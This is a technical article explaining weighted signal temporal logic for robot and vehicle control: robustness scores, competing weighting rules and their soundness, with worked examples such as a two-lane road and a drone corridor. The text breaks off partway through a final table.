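# Weighted signal temporal logic: encoding priorities and preferences among requirements

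## Signal temporal logic and what its unweighted score leaves out

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time, such as the speed of a car or the temperature of a room. Engineers use it to check recordings of a system against a requirement and to compute control inputs that make a robot or vehicle meet one. Besides a yes-or-no result, STL gives each recording a number, called its robustness, that measures by how much the recording meets or violates the requirement. Weighted signal temporal logic (wSTL) assigns positive weights to parts of the requirement and to moments in time, so that the robustness also reflects their relative importance.

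STL dates from 2004 and extends an older language, linear temporal logic. The tutorial *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains that STL formulas apply to continuous signals instead of discrete sequences and can carry explicit time limits.

### Formulas and their truth

A signal is a record of one or more real-valued quantities over time, here at whole time steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. The smallest formula is a predicate, a basic inequality on the signal at one moment. For example, "speed is at most 10" is a predicate that can be written as 10 − v ≥ 0, where v is the speed. Larger formulas combine or modify smaller ones using "not", "and", "or" and timed operators. "Always" with the interval [0,5] requires its formula to hold at every step from now to five steps ahead. "Eventually" with the same interval requires it to hold at one or more of those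 steps. "Until" requires one formula to hold until a second becomes true, which must happen within the interval.

Operators can be nested, as in "always[0,7] eventually[0,3] (S > 0)", an example from *Specifying User Preferences Using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020), the letter that introduced wSTL. For each step from 0 to 7, the signal S must be positive at that step or at one of the next three, so checking the formula can require a recording up to step 10.

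### Robustness

A true-or-false verdict is the same for a car that slightly exceeds a limit of 10 and a car that doubles it. In 2010, Donzé and Maler's *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* restated an earlier measure by Fainekos and Pappas as a recursion that mirrors the definition of truth, with real numbers in place of true and false. The score of a predicate is its margin, the signed amount by which the signal meets or breaks it. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest score over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

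The table follows the definitions in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2017). In the table, ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of formula φ at time t.

| Formula at time t | True when | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| predicate f ≥ 0 | the inequality holds at t | the value of f at t |
| not φ | φ is false at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | both are true | min(ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t)) |
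| φ₁ or φ₂ | at least one is true | max(ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t)) |
| always[a,b] φ | φ is true at every t′ from t+a to t+b | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over those t′ |
| eventually[a,b] φ | φ is true at some t′ from t+a to t+b | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over those t′ |
| φ₁ until[a,b] φ₂ | φ₂ is true at some t′ from t+a to t+b, and φ₁ at every step from t to t′ | the maximum over t′ of the smaller of ρ(φ₂, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ₁, t″) for t″ from t to t′ |

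Papers differ on small points, for instance on whether φ₁ must still hold at the very instant when φ₂ takes over.

Suppose a car's speed at steps 0 to 5 is 6, 8, 9, 7, 4, 1, and the requirement is "always[0,5] speed at most 10, and eventually[3,5] speed at most 3". The margins for the speed limit, 10 − v, are 4, 2, 1, 3, 6, 9, and "always" takes the smallest, 1. The margins for slowing down, 3 − v, are −4, −1 and 2 at steps 3, 4 and 5, and "eventually" takes the largest, 2. The "and" then gives min(1, 2) = 1. If the car had reached 12 at step 2, the first clause and the whole formula would both have scored −2.

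A signal satisfies the formula if its robustness score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. This property is called soundness. It follows by working up from the formula's simplest parts, because a minimum is positive exactly when all its arguments are, a maximum is positive exactly when at least one is, and "not" flips the sign. A score of zero does not determine whether the signal satisfies the formula.

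The size of a positive score also gives a margin for error. By a theorem of Donzé and Maler, if a signal scores r > 0, then any other signal whose predicate values differ from the first signal's by less than r at every moment also satisfies the formula. In the example, r is 1, so a car whose speed differs from the recorded speed by less than 1 at each step also meets the requirement.

However, the score depends only on the worst case. The 1 in the example comes entirely from the speed at step 2. If the car slows to 0 at the end instead of 1, the second clause improves from 2 to 3, but the overall score stays at 1. Mehdipour and colleagues call this dependence on one instant "locality", and use "masking" for the way the most extreme part of a formula hides the rest.

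A minimum also compares margins in whatever units the designer chose. Suppose a car is 1 metre per second under its speed limit and 2 metres clear of an obstacle. The speed clause sets the score. If speeds are expressed in kilometres per hour instead, the speed margin becomes 3.6 and the obstacle clause sets the score, even though the car's speed and position are the same. The classical score is therefore not quite "unweighted", because the scaling of the predicates acts as a hidden set of weights, which the designer may not have chosen deliberately.

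### Choosing a controller by its score

Because robustness is a number, an optimiser can search for the control inputs that make it large. The unweighted problem, as Mehdipour and colleagues write it out, is to choose the inputs u that

maximise ρ(φ, trajectory produced by u) − λ · J,

where J is a control cost such as fuel or effort, the trajectory has to obey the physics of the system, and ρ has to be positive. The number λ sets how much robustness the designer will give up to save a unit of cost. Say one plan has robustness 1.0 at cost 10, and another has robustness 0.6 at cost 4. With λ = 0.05 the totals are 0.5 and 0.4, and the first plan wins. With λ = 0.1 they are 0 and 0.2, and the second wins. Kurtz and Lin (2022), in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*, have no λ in their version, but they scale the matrices of the cost term to the same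 effect. Either way, the designer is setting numbers by judgement before any weight enters the formula.

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Engineers use one here because minimum, maximum and "or" all involve picking one case out of several, and a variable restricted to 0 or 1 can record which case was picked. They also use one because an exact solver then finds the best plan if one exists.

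Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, still call mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) the dominant approach, and they say its computing time grows exponentially with both the time span of the formula and the number of predicates. On one nested formula over 30 steps, Raman and colleagues' solver took about 0.2 seconds when the constraints encoded only truth, and 239 seconds when they encoded robustness. Others, including Mehdipour and colleagues, replace the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations and use gradient ascent, which is faster but can stop at a plan that is only locally best.

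If no trajectory satisfies φ, a solver that requires ρ > 0 has no solution to return. Raman and colleagues suggest relaxing the condition to ρ > −ε for some small ε, which allows a limited violation. The optimiser then chooses among trajectories that all violate φ, so the score needs to rank them as the designer would.

### Early and late

Mehdipour and colleagues begin with a case where nothing is broken. The requirement is "eventually[0,5] (S > 0)", and there are two signals:

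- S₁ = 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0
- S₂ = 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1

Both reach a maximum of 1 inside the window, so both score 1. If S measures whether an ambulance has arrived, most people would want S₁ to score higher, but the classical score cannot express that preference.

Rewriting the formula only partly helps. A tighter deadline, "eventually[0,1] (S > 0)", separates the signals, but it turns a preference into an obligation that S₂ does not meet. Allowing either deadline, "eventually[0,1] (S > 0) or eventually[0,5] (S > 0)", restores the tie because "or" takes the larger score, which is 1 for both signals.

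Donzé and Maler had noticed a related problem ten years earlier. They drew three signals for an "eventually" formula: one positive for much of the window, one with a brief spike, and one that turns positive just before the deadline. All three have the same peak and therefore the same robustness, even though a slight delay would make the last one fail. To distinguish such signals, they proposed a separate measure, time robustness, which is how far events can shift in time before the formula's truth value changes. This tolerance to mistiming differs from a preference for earlier events. A pulse of a given width has the same time robustness near the start of the window as in the middle, provided it lies wholly inside.

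### The two-lane road

The harder case is one where the requirements collide. Mehdipour and colleagues take a scenario from Vasile, Tumova and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum-violation scLTL motion planning for mobility-on-demand*, in which a car drives along a two-lane road with an obstruction ahead. The formula has three clauses joined by "and":

- eventually[0,7] Green: the car reaches the goal region within seven steps
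- always[0,7] not Blocked: it never enters the blocked area
- always[0,7] Lane: it never leaves its lane

The blocked area lies across the car's lane, between the start and the goal. Trajectory c₁ stays in the lane and passes straight through the blocked area, while c₂ goes around it through the other lane. A car that waits behind the blocked area obeys both driving rules but never reaches the goal. No trajectory satisfies all three clauses, and the formula doesn't specify which one should give way.

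With the positivity condition relaxed, the classical score can still be used to choose between the two options. Suppose that going around (c₂) takes the car 2 metres outside its lane, while driving through (c₁) takes it at most 1 metre inside the edge of the blocked area. The robustness of c₂ is then −2 and that of c₁ is −1, so the optimiser sends the car into the obstruction. If the obstruction were larger and c₁ went 3 metres deep, the optimiser would choose c₂ instead. The choice depends on the dimensions of the road, even though it is a question of safety. In the version by Mehdipour and colleagues, c₁ and c₂ break their respective rules by the same amount, so they tie when both rules have equal importance.

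For one known conflict, the engineer can write the exception into the formula, as in "stay in lane unless the lane is blocked". But Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, argue that listing every combination of conflicting rules in advance is cumbersome and often intractable. In a similar scene of theirs, lane boundaries keep a car from passing a broken-down vehicle, and the best trajectory avoids the collision, makes progress and returns to the lane afterwards. They find this trajectory by ranking the rules in a strict priority order, which is the main alternative to weights.

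### What a designer may want to say

Mehdipour and colleagues separate wishes that the word "preference" tends to run together.

In the two-lane road example, the unweighted score leaves out how important each clause is. Every clause is obligatory, but the designer wants to state which violation would be worse. Importance can also matter when all the clauses hold, since a designer may want a wider margin on one clause than on another.

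A designer may also prefer one way of satisfying a formula over another. In another of their examples, a robot has to visit region A or region B on its way to region C, and A and B lie symmetrically about its starting direction. Visiting either one fully satisfies the formula, but the designer might prefer A, perhaps because the floor there is better. The robot can follow this preference without breaking any rule.

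Both can also apply to timing. Under "eventually", the designer may prefer some of the acceptable times for success over others, as with the ambulance. Under "always", the formula must hold at every moment, but the designer may want to specify that a lapse at the start of the interval is worse than one in the middle.

wSTL has a place for all of this: a positive number for each clause under an "and" or an "or", and one for each time step under an "always" or an "eventually". The numbers add up fast. The road formula has three clauses and three timed operators over eight time steps each, which makes room for 27 weights in a problem where the unweighted version had only λ.

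Those 27 numbers can serve two purposes. A designer might decide beforehand that hitting an obstruction is worse than leaving the lane, set the weights to match, and find that the car also behaves sensibly on roads the designer never looked at. The weights would then express the designer's intent. Or the designer might look at c₁ and c₂, prefer c₂, and adjust the weights until c₂ scores higher, in which case they only record a choice made by other means. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, observe that earlier work assumed weighted formulas were expressive enough to order trajectories by preference, and supported this assumption only with experiments. Expressiveness would not settle which purpose the weights serve, because a formula flexible enough to match any user's ranking can also match the ranking implied by any controller.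 Do weights express what a designer or user wants better than the plain score does, or do they mainly add parameters to tune until the formula agrees with a controller already chosen?

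## Three ways to put weights into the score

Whether a weight expresses intent depends on how it affects the score, and published definitions differ on this. Mehdipour and colleagues specified how to write a weighted formula but allowed many ways of computing its robustness. Researchers now compute "weighted robustness" by at least three rules, two of which can push a controller in opposite directions with the same weights.

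### Weighted formulas

wSTL puts weights on the clauses of "and" and "or" and on the time steps of "always" and "eventually", while predicates and "not" have none. The weights play no part in truth: a signal satisfies the weighted formula exactly when it satisfies the same formula with the weights erased.

Mehdipour and colleagues call a weight's meaning *importance* under "and" and "always", where everything has to hold, and *priority* under "or" and "eventually", where one success is enough.

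One example is a weight function over the interval from 10 to 60, with peaks at four moments. Applied to an "eventually" operator, it expresses a preference for the task to happen at one of those moments. Applied to an "always" operator, the task must still hold throughout the interval, and the peaks mark when holding matters most.

To compute a score, weighted signal temporal logic replaces the plain minimum and maximum with functions of the clause scores and the weights. For the score to be sound, the result must have the same sign as the plain minimum (for "and" and "always") or the plain maximum (for "or" and "eventually") whenever that minimum or maximum is not zero. Many functions satisfy this condition.

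### The normalised rule

The version that Mehdipour and colleagues work out first converts the weights into shares, w̄ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + w_N). If the clauses of an "and" score r₁, …, r_N, the whole scores

min over i of ((½ − w̄ᵢ) · sign(rᵢ) + ½) · rᵢ.

The bracket takes one of two values, depending on whether the clause holds. The rule for "or" comes from negating the clauses, applying the rule for "and", and negating the result. "Always" and "eventually" work like "and" and "or", with time steps in place of clauses.

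| Factor on a clause or time step | It holds | It fails |
|---|---|---|
| "and", "always" | 1 − w̄ᵢ | w̄ᵢ |
| "or", "eventually" | w̄ᵢ | 1 − w̄ᵢ |

The factor 1 − w̄ᵢ gives an important clause more influence by shrinking its score. The total is the minimum of the weighted scores, so the shrunken score becomes the minimum, and an optimiser has to improve that clause to raise the total.

Their example for "and" is "always[1,6] (S ≥ 1) and always[2,5] (S ≤ 3)" with weights 4 and 2, so the shares are 2/3 and 1/3. One signal satisfies both clauses with a score of 0.25 each:

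min(1/3 × 0.25, 2/3 × 0.25) = 0.083.

Another violates both by 0.25:

min(2/3 × −0.25, 1/3 × −0.25) = −0.166.

The clause with weight 4 determines the score both times. Weights can also reverse the order of raw violations. In the journal version of the example, Mehdipour and colleagues add one signal that violates only the heavier clause, by 0.5, and another that violates only the lighter clause, by 0.75. The first scores −0.33 and the second −0.25, so the smaller violation counts as worse.

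The example for "or" is "eventually[4,6] (S ≤ 1) or eventually[3,6] (S ≥ 2)" with weights 10 and 1. A signal that meets the first alternative by 0.5 and misses the second by 0.8 scores

max(10/11 × 0.5, 10/11 × −0.8) = 0.45.

A signal that misses the first by 1.3 and meets the second by 0.5 scores

max(1/11 × −1.3, 1/11 × 0.5) = 0.045.

Both signals satisfy the formula by the same margin, but the first scores ten times as high. A third signal misses both alternatives by the same distance. Its score comes from the high-priority alternative, so an optimiser starting from that signal moves towards the region the designer prefers.

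Converting weights to shares changes the score even when the weights are equal. Two equally weighted clauses that both score 1 combine to ½, whereas plain robustness would give 1. With equal time weights, "always" multiplies a violation by 1/10 over ten steps and by 1/50 over fifty. The scores of two rules broken by the same distance can therefore differ by a factor of five before the "and" that joins them is weighted. The worked examples take the clause scores as given, so this factor does not appear in them.

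### The multiplying rule

Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, drop the shares and multiply each score by its weight:

- "and": min(w₁r₁, w₂r₂)
- "or": max(w₁r₁, w₂r₂)
- "always": the minimum over t′ of w(t′) · r(t′)
- "eventually": the maximum over t′ of w(t′) · r(t′)

"Until" needs two weights for each time step t′ in its interval. One multiplies the score of the second formula at t′, and the other multiplies the lowest score of the first formula up to that point. The rule takes the smaller of the two products at each t′ and then the largest result over all t′.

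Their worked example is "eventually (−s₁ ≥ 0 and s₂ ≥ 0)" on a signal four steps long, with weights 1 and 2 on the "and".

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −s₁ | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| s₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Plain "and" | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted "and" | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Time weight | 1.5 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Product | −1.5 | 0.3 | 6 | 2.4 |

The plain score is 2, from step 3, and the weighted score is 6, from step 2. The weighted score can't be used as a margin for error because Donzé and Maler's theorem applies only to the plain score.

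With every weight equal to 1, this rule returns the plain robustness. Scaling all the inputs of a minimum or maximum by a positive factor scales the result by the same factor, so the rule in effect multiplies each predicate at each time by the product of all the weights above it, which Karagulle and colleagues call its base weight. Multiplying a predicate by a positive number is the same as changing its units, so a weight of 3.6 on a speed clause has exactly the same effect as the earlier switch to kilometres per hour. The multiplying rule therefore makes those hidden weights explicit, and a designer could get the effect of any clause weight by rescaling the predicates inside that clause.

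### Which way a weight pushes

Suppose two clauses have weights 2 and 1, and a signal satisfies both by a margin of 0.25. Under the normalised rule, an "and" scores min(1/3 × 0.25, 2/3 × 0.25) = 0.083, and the heavier clause determines the score. Under the multiplying rule, it scores min(2 × 0.25, 1 × 0.25) = 0.25, and the lighter clause determines the score. If the signal violates both clauses by 0.25, the score is −0.167 under the normalised rule and −0.5 under the multiplying rule, and the heavier clause determines both. The table also includes the same calculation for "or".

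| Operator | Both clauses score | Normalised rule | Multiplying rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and", "always" | 0.25 | 0.083, from the heavier | 0.25, from the lighter |
| "and", "always" | −0.25 | −0.167, from the heavier | −0.5, from the heavier |
| "or", "eventually" | 0.25 | 0.167, from the heavier | 0.5, from the heavier |
| "or", "eventually" | −0.25 | −0.083, from the heavier | −0.25, from the lighter |

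The difference changes what a controller does. Suppose a drone flies along a corridor 6 metres wide and has to stay at least 1.5 metres from each wall, which leaves 3 metres of spare margin to divide between the two sides. People work along the left wall, so the designer puts weight 2 on the left clause and weight 1 on the right. Maximising the normalised score gives the left side 2 metres of the spare margin and the right side 1, which puts the drone 3.5 metres from the people. Maximising the multiplied score gives the left side 1 metre and the right side 2, which puts the drone 2.5 metres from the people, closer than the 3 metres it would keep with no weights.

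If the required clearance rises to 4.5 metres, the corridor is too narrow to provide it on both sides. Under both rules, the drone then flies 3.5 metres from the people on the left, 1 metre short of the requirement, and falls 2 metres short on the right.

Under the normalised rule, a higher weight therefore means a more important clause when margins are equal. Under the multiplying rule, whether it does depends on the operator and on whether the clauses hold. A large multiplying weight on an obligatory clause increases the penalty for violating it, but also makes a small positive margin look large. For any fixed positive margin, a large enough weight stops the clause from affecting the score.

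Karagulle and colleagues learn weights from comparisons between trajectories that all obey the traffic rules, so every trajectory has a positive score. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, use the same rule and call the result interpretable because the weights represent the importance of subformulas or moments. That reading works for an "or", but in an "and" whose clauses all hold, a large weight makes a clause less likely to determine which trajectory scores higher.

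The normalised rule gives heavier items more influence, but when the formula holds, this effect shrinks as the number of items grows. Suppose an "always" covers 50 steps and the designer doubles the weight on one of them. If the formula holds, the factor on that step is 1 − 2/51 = 0.961, and on the others it is 1 − 1/51 = 0.980. The doubled step sets the score only if its margin is less than about 2% above the smallest of the others. If the formula fails at several steps, the factors are 2/51 and 1/51, so a violation at the doubled step counts twice as much as an equal one elsewhere. Time weights under "always" therefore strongly affect which violation counts as worse, but have little effect on which steps need a wide margin.

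### The averaging rule

In *Neural Network for Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, Yan and Julius (2021) wanted weights that a network could learn by gradient descent, and raised two objections to the normalised rule.

Under the normalised rule, a clause with zero weight can still decide the score. In one example, three clauses score 1, 3 and 3, with shares 0, ½ and ½. The rule gives min(1 × 1, ½ × 3, ½ × 3) = 1, which comes from the clause that should not matter. wSTL does not allow zero weights, but a share of 0.001 gives almost the same result. This mattered in practice to Yan and Julius, who set small weights to zero to save memory.

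They also object that the normalised rule keeps the locality of the plain score, so a clause that is not the bottleneck has no influence, however large its weight.

They ask three things of a replacement:

- *Non-influence of zero weights*: a clause with weight zero does not affect the score.
- *Ordering of influence*: if two clauses have equal scores, a small change in the heavier one moves the total more.
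- *Monotonicity*: the total does not fall when the clause scores rise.

Their rule for "and" is a weighted average,

(Σ w̄ᵢ sᵢ rᵢ) / (Σ w̄ᵢ sᵢ), where sᵢ = e^(−rᵢ/σ) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/σ).

The extra factor sᵢ is largest for the clause with the lowest score. The parameter σ > 0 controls how strongly the average is weighted towards that clause. With equal weights and a very small σ, the result approaches the plain minimum. For "or", we again negate the scores before averaging and negate the result afterwards. The temporal operators average over time steps in the same way.

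On the example with scores 1, 3 and 3, the rule gives 3, as intended. When two clauses both score 0.25, it gives 0.25 whatever the weights, because the average of equal numbers is that number. The weights still affect how much the overall score changes when one clause's score changes. With weights 2 and 1, raising the heavier clause's score by 0.03 raises the overall score by about 0.02, while raising the lighter clause's score by the same amount raises it by about 0.01.

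Monotonicity holds only in a weak sense. Yan and Julius's inequality adds the same amount to every clause's score, which leaves the factors sᵢ unchanged and raises the average by that amount. But raising one clause's score alone can lower the average. With σ = 1, equal weights and clause scores of 0 and 3, the average is 0.14. If the second score rises to 4, its factor shrinks faster than the score grows, and the average drops to 0.07. An optimiser could therefore raise the average by lowering the score of a clause that is already satisfied by a wide margin.

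The zero-weight objection is also weaker than it looks when the clause is obligatory. A signal close to violating such a clause is also close to violating the whole formula, so any sound, continuous score must approach zero there, however little the designer cares about the clause. Yan and Julius avoid this by giving up soundness, since their average can be positive even when one clause fails.

### Weighted means and discounting

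Averages can also keep the sign right. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, had already proposed an unweighted score, AGM robustness, that counts every clause and every time step. They wanted to reward a controller for meeting a requirement more often and by more, and not only for improving its worst moment. The weighted version in the wSTL letter gives an "and" the score

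- r₁^w̄₁ × r₂^w̄₂ × … × r_N^w̄_N, a weighted geometric mean, if every clause has a positive score;
- Σ w̄ᵢ · min(rᵢ, 0), a weighted sum of the violations alone, otherwise.

For "or", the weighted sum and the weighted geometric mean switch roles. If at least one alternative holds, the score is the weighted sum of only the positive scores. If none holds, the score is the negative of the weighted geometric mean of the violations.

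With equal weights, the newer formula does not quite reproduce the 2019 score, which multiplies the numbers 1 + rᵢ, takes the root, and subtracts 1. Clauses at 0.2 and 0.8 score 0.47 under the older formula and 0.40 under the newer one. As one clause falls to zero while the other stays at 0.8, the older score approaches 0.34 and then jumps to 0, whereas the newer one declines smoothly to 0.

In the corridor, the weighted AGM score gives the same result as the normalised rule when both clearances are possible, and the drone flies 3.5 metres from the people. When they are not both possible, the score is a plain weighted sum, and the best-scoring solution puts the entire shortfall on the lighter clause. The drone then keeps its full 4.5 metres on the left and is 3 metres short on the right.

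The AGM score also handles the ambulance problem, where an early arrival and a late one tie. Suppose each step from 0 to 5 counts half as much as the one before, so the shares are 32/63, 16/63, 8/63 and so on. A signal that reaches 1 only at step 1 scores 16/63 = 0.25, and one that does so only at step 5 scores 1/63 = 0.02. The normalised rule gives the same two scores. Mehdipour and colleagues add a signal that stays at 1 for steps 1, 2 and 3. The normalised rule ties it with the first signal, but the AGM score rises to 28/63 = 0.44. Whether that is an improvement depends on the task. If the ambulance only has to arrive, a designer who wanted to reward early arrival has also rewarded staying longer, which the task doesn't require.

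A published example of discounting uses the weights γ^(t−1) for "eventually[0,3] (S ≥ 0)", where γ sets how much each step counts relative to the one before it.

| Signal | Plain robustness | Unweighted AGM | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₄ | 1 | 0.375 | 0.330 | 0.133 | 0.005 |
| S₅ | 1 | 0.375 | 0.420 | 0.666 | 0.945 |
| S₆ | 1 | 0.375 | 0.367 | 0.300 | 0.090 |

The numbers fit three signals that each reach 1 once and 0.5 once. S₅ reaches 1 at step 0 and 0.5 at step 1, S₆ at steps 1 and 3, and S₄ at steps 3 and 2. With γ = 0.5, steps 0 to 3 get 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15 of the weight, so S₅ scores 8/15 × 1 + 4/15 × 0.5 = 0.67. Each of the two unweighted scores is the same for all three signals.

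All three discount factors produce the same order, S₅ above S₆ above S₄, and only the gaps between the scores change. Those gaps matter once the designer subtracts a control cost, because a large gap justifies spending more fuel to arrive early. In other cases γ also changes the order, so preferring earlier satisfaction is not enough to determine γ. For example, if one signal reaches 0.4 at step 0 and another reaches 1 at step 1, the later one scores higher if γ is above 0.4 and lower if γ is below 0.4.

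Later work extends these means. Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures*, combine a weighted geometric mean of the positive scores with a weighted power mean of the violations, and smooth the transition between them. An exponent moves the power mean closer to the worst case. Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic*, replace the list of time weights with a density over continuous time. Times with larger weights have more influence on both the score and its gradient. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026) points out that, for a related generalised-mean score that Mehdipour and co-authors proposed in 2025, a score above some margin guarantees that the formula holds, but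 in general not that it holds by that margin.

### The two-lane road with weights

In the road scenario, Mehdipour and colleagues use the weighted AGM score to choose between c₁, which drives through the blocked area, and c₂, which leaves its lane to go around. With equal time weights, the blocked-area clause scores −2/8 on c₁ and the lane clause scores −2/8 on c₂, because each has two bad steps out of eight, if each bad step counts −1. The clauses that hold contribute nothing, so the total score for c₁ or c₂ is −2/8 times the share of the clause it violates.

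With equal weights, c₁ and c₂ remain tied. With weights 1, 2 and 1 on the goal, the blocked area and the lane, c₁ scores −0.125 and c₂ scores −0.063, so the car goes around. The normalised and multiplying rules lead to the same choice here. This case, which motivated wSTL, involves a violated "and", where the two rules agree on the direction in which a weight changes the score.

Any weight on the blocked area above the weight on the lane is enough, but only because the two violations in the example are equal. If going around kept the car out of its lane for five steps instead of two, the blocked area would need more than 2.5 times the weight of the lane. Likewise, in the earlier variant, where c₂ goes 2 metres outside the lane and c₁ goes 1 metre into the blocked area, the normalised and multiplying rules need a ratio above 2. The weights act as an exchange rate between the two requirements,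 and at any fixed rate, a long enough detour makes entering the blocked area score better. A designer who thinks that hitting something is always worse than leaving the lane therefore cannot express this with one pair of weights for every road.

The weight on the goal also matters, although the published comparison covers only c₁ and c₂. A car that waits behind the blocked area fails only the goal clause, which scores −1 if every step short of the goal counts −1. With weights of 1, 2 and 1 on the goal, the blocked area and the lane, waiting scores −0.25 and going around scores well above that. If the designer then multiplies both driving weights by ten to stress safe driving, the weights become 1, 20 and 10. Going around now scores −0.081 and waiting scores −0.032, so the car waits. Both settings weigh the blocked area at twice the lane and rank c₂ above c₁, so a designer who checked only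 those two trajectories would see no difference between the settings.

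## What the weights cannot change: proofs and their exceptions

A weight should change how two signals compare without changing whether either meets the requirement. This holds under the multiplying rule for all positive weights. It holds under the normalised rule only with a condition that the rule's published definition omits. The averaging rule can give a positive score to a signal that violates the formula.

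### Why positive factors are safe

In their 2023 paper, Karagulle and colleagues prove that the weighted score is sound by showing that it always has the same sign as the plain score, which is sound.

The proof starts from the predicates and works up through the operators, as it does for the plain score. Predicates carry no weights, so their plain and weighted scores are equal. "Not" flips the sign of both scores, so they still agree in sign. For every other operator, suppose the plain and weighted scores of each clause or time step agree in sign. Multiplying by a positive weight keeps positive scores positive, negative scores negative and zero scores zero, so the minimum or maximum of the weighted scores has the same sign as that of the plain scores.

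Every signal with a positive score therefore ranks above every signal that violates the formula, whatever the weights. With four satisfying and three violating signals, the weights can change the order only within each group, so at most 4! × 3! = 144 of the 5,040 possible orders can occur. If a passenger prefers a rolling stop to a full stop at a stop sign, no weights can reproduce that preference. In that case, the learning method in the 2023 paper looks for weights that match as many of the passenger's comparisons as possible. A designer can let an algorithm learn the weights without the risk that it will rank a rule-breaking trajectory above a lawful one.

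The same argument applies inside a formula. Karagulle and colleagues showed in 2025 that a part whose sign is opposite to that of the whole never affects the score, so they drop such parts before learning. On the two-lane road, c₁ breaks only the blocked-area clause, at two steps, so its multiplied score depends only on that clause's weight and the time weights at those steps. The same goes for c₂ and the lane clause. Comparing c₁ with c₂ can therefore help a designer tune at most six of the 27 weights.

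### Ties at zero

A score of exactly zero stays at zero under any weights, so signals that score zero stay tied. This matters mainly for equalities. Written with inequalities, "speed = 0" becomes "v ≥ 0 and −v ≥ 0", which scores min(v, −v) = −|v|. A car moving at 2 metres per second scores −2, and a stationary car scores 0, the highest possible score. An "and" that contains this clause can't score above 0 either. So if a rule requires a complete stop, all cars that obey it get the same score under any weights, however smoothly they brake.

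Researchers also disagree about whether zero robustness counts as satisfaction or violation. *TLINet* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024), a neural network that learns STL formulas from data, treats it as a violation, which fits the paper's strict inequalities. *SparseMax-dSTL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as satisfaction.

Karagulle and colleagues note that equalities are common in driving rules. As a workaround, they replace the equality with a new signal b as the predicate, which is +∞ when the equality holds and −∞ otherwise. If the equality holds whenever the rule requires it, this clause scores +∞, and the "and" takes its score from the other clauses, where weights have an effect. If the equality fails, the whole formula scores −∞. A car creeping at 0.1 metres per second and a car doing 10 therefore both score −∞, so the score no longer ranks violations of the rule.

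The workaround also has to cover every clause whose margin is 0 at a standstill. The stop-sign formula in the same paper is "eventually always (x − x_stop ≥ 0 and v = 0), and always v ≥ 0", where x is the car's position. Even with "v = 0" replaced, the printed formula can't score above 0 for a car that stops, because "always v ≥ 0" also has a margin of 0 while the car stands still. The experiment did separate the trajectories, so the code presumably handles this clause differently.

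A tolerance would be simpler. The clause "|v| is at most 0.1" gives a stationary car a score of 0.1. But it caps the whole "and" at 0.1, so another clause affects the score only if its margin is below 0.1. Under the multiplying rule, a weight of 100 on the tolerance clause raises the cap to 10.

### Where the normalised rule fails

Mehdipour and colleagues state a soundness theorem for any way of combining scores that meets their sign condition, but only sketch the proof, for lack of space. The condition must be checked separately for each rule. The normalised rule meets it if each operator has at least two clauses or time steps, because every share w̄ then lies strictly between 0 and 1, so both of the rule's factors, w̄ and 1 − w̄, are positive.

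With a single clause or time step, the share is 1 and the other factor is 0. A signal that satisfies "always[5,5]", a requirement about one instant, scores 0 whatever its margin, and a signal that misses "eventually[5,5]" also scores 0.

In continuous time, the rule divides the weights by their integral over the interval, so the share becomes a density, which can exceed 1. Suppose an "always" covers 5 seconds with constant weight. The density is 0.2 per second, and the factor on a satisfied moment is 0.8. If the designer measures time in minutes, the interval is 1/12 of a minute, the density is 12 per minute, and the factor is −11. A signal that satisfies the requirement by 0.25 throughout scores 0.2 in seconds and −2.75 in minutes.

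For "eventually", the error is more dangerous. A signal that misses the target by 0.25 throughout scores +2.75 when time is measured in minutes, so a controller that requires a positive score would accept it. The score can have the wrong sign on any interval shorter than one unit of time, and on longer ones if the weights have narrow peaks. Sampling the signal at two or more steps avoids the problem.

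### Where averages fail

Yan and Julius do not include soundness among the three properties they require of the averaging rule. In each row of the table, one clause of an "and" fails, so a sound score would be negative.

| Clause margins | Shares | σ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 and 5 | 0.01 and 0.99 | 1 | +1.82 |
| −0.1 and 5 | 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| −0.01 and 0.5 | 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.1 | +0.18 |
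| −0.1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | +0.17 |
| −10 and 500 | 0.01 and 0.99 | 1 | −10 |

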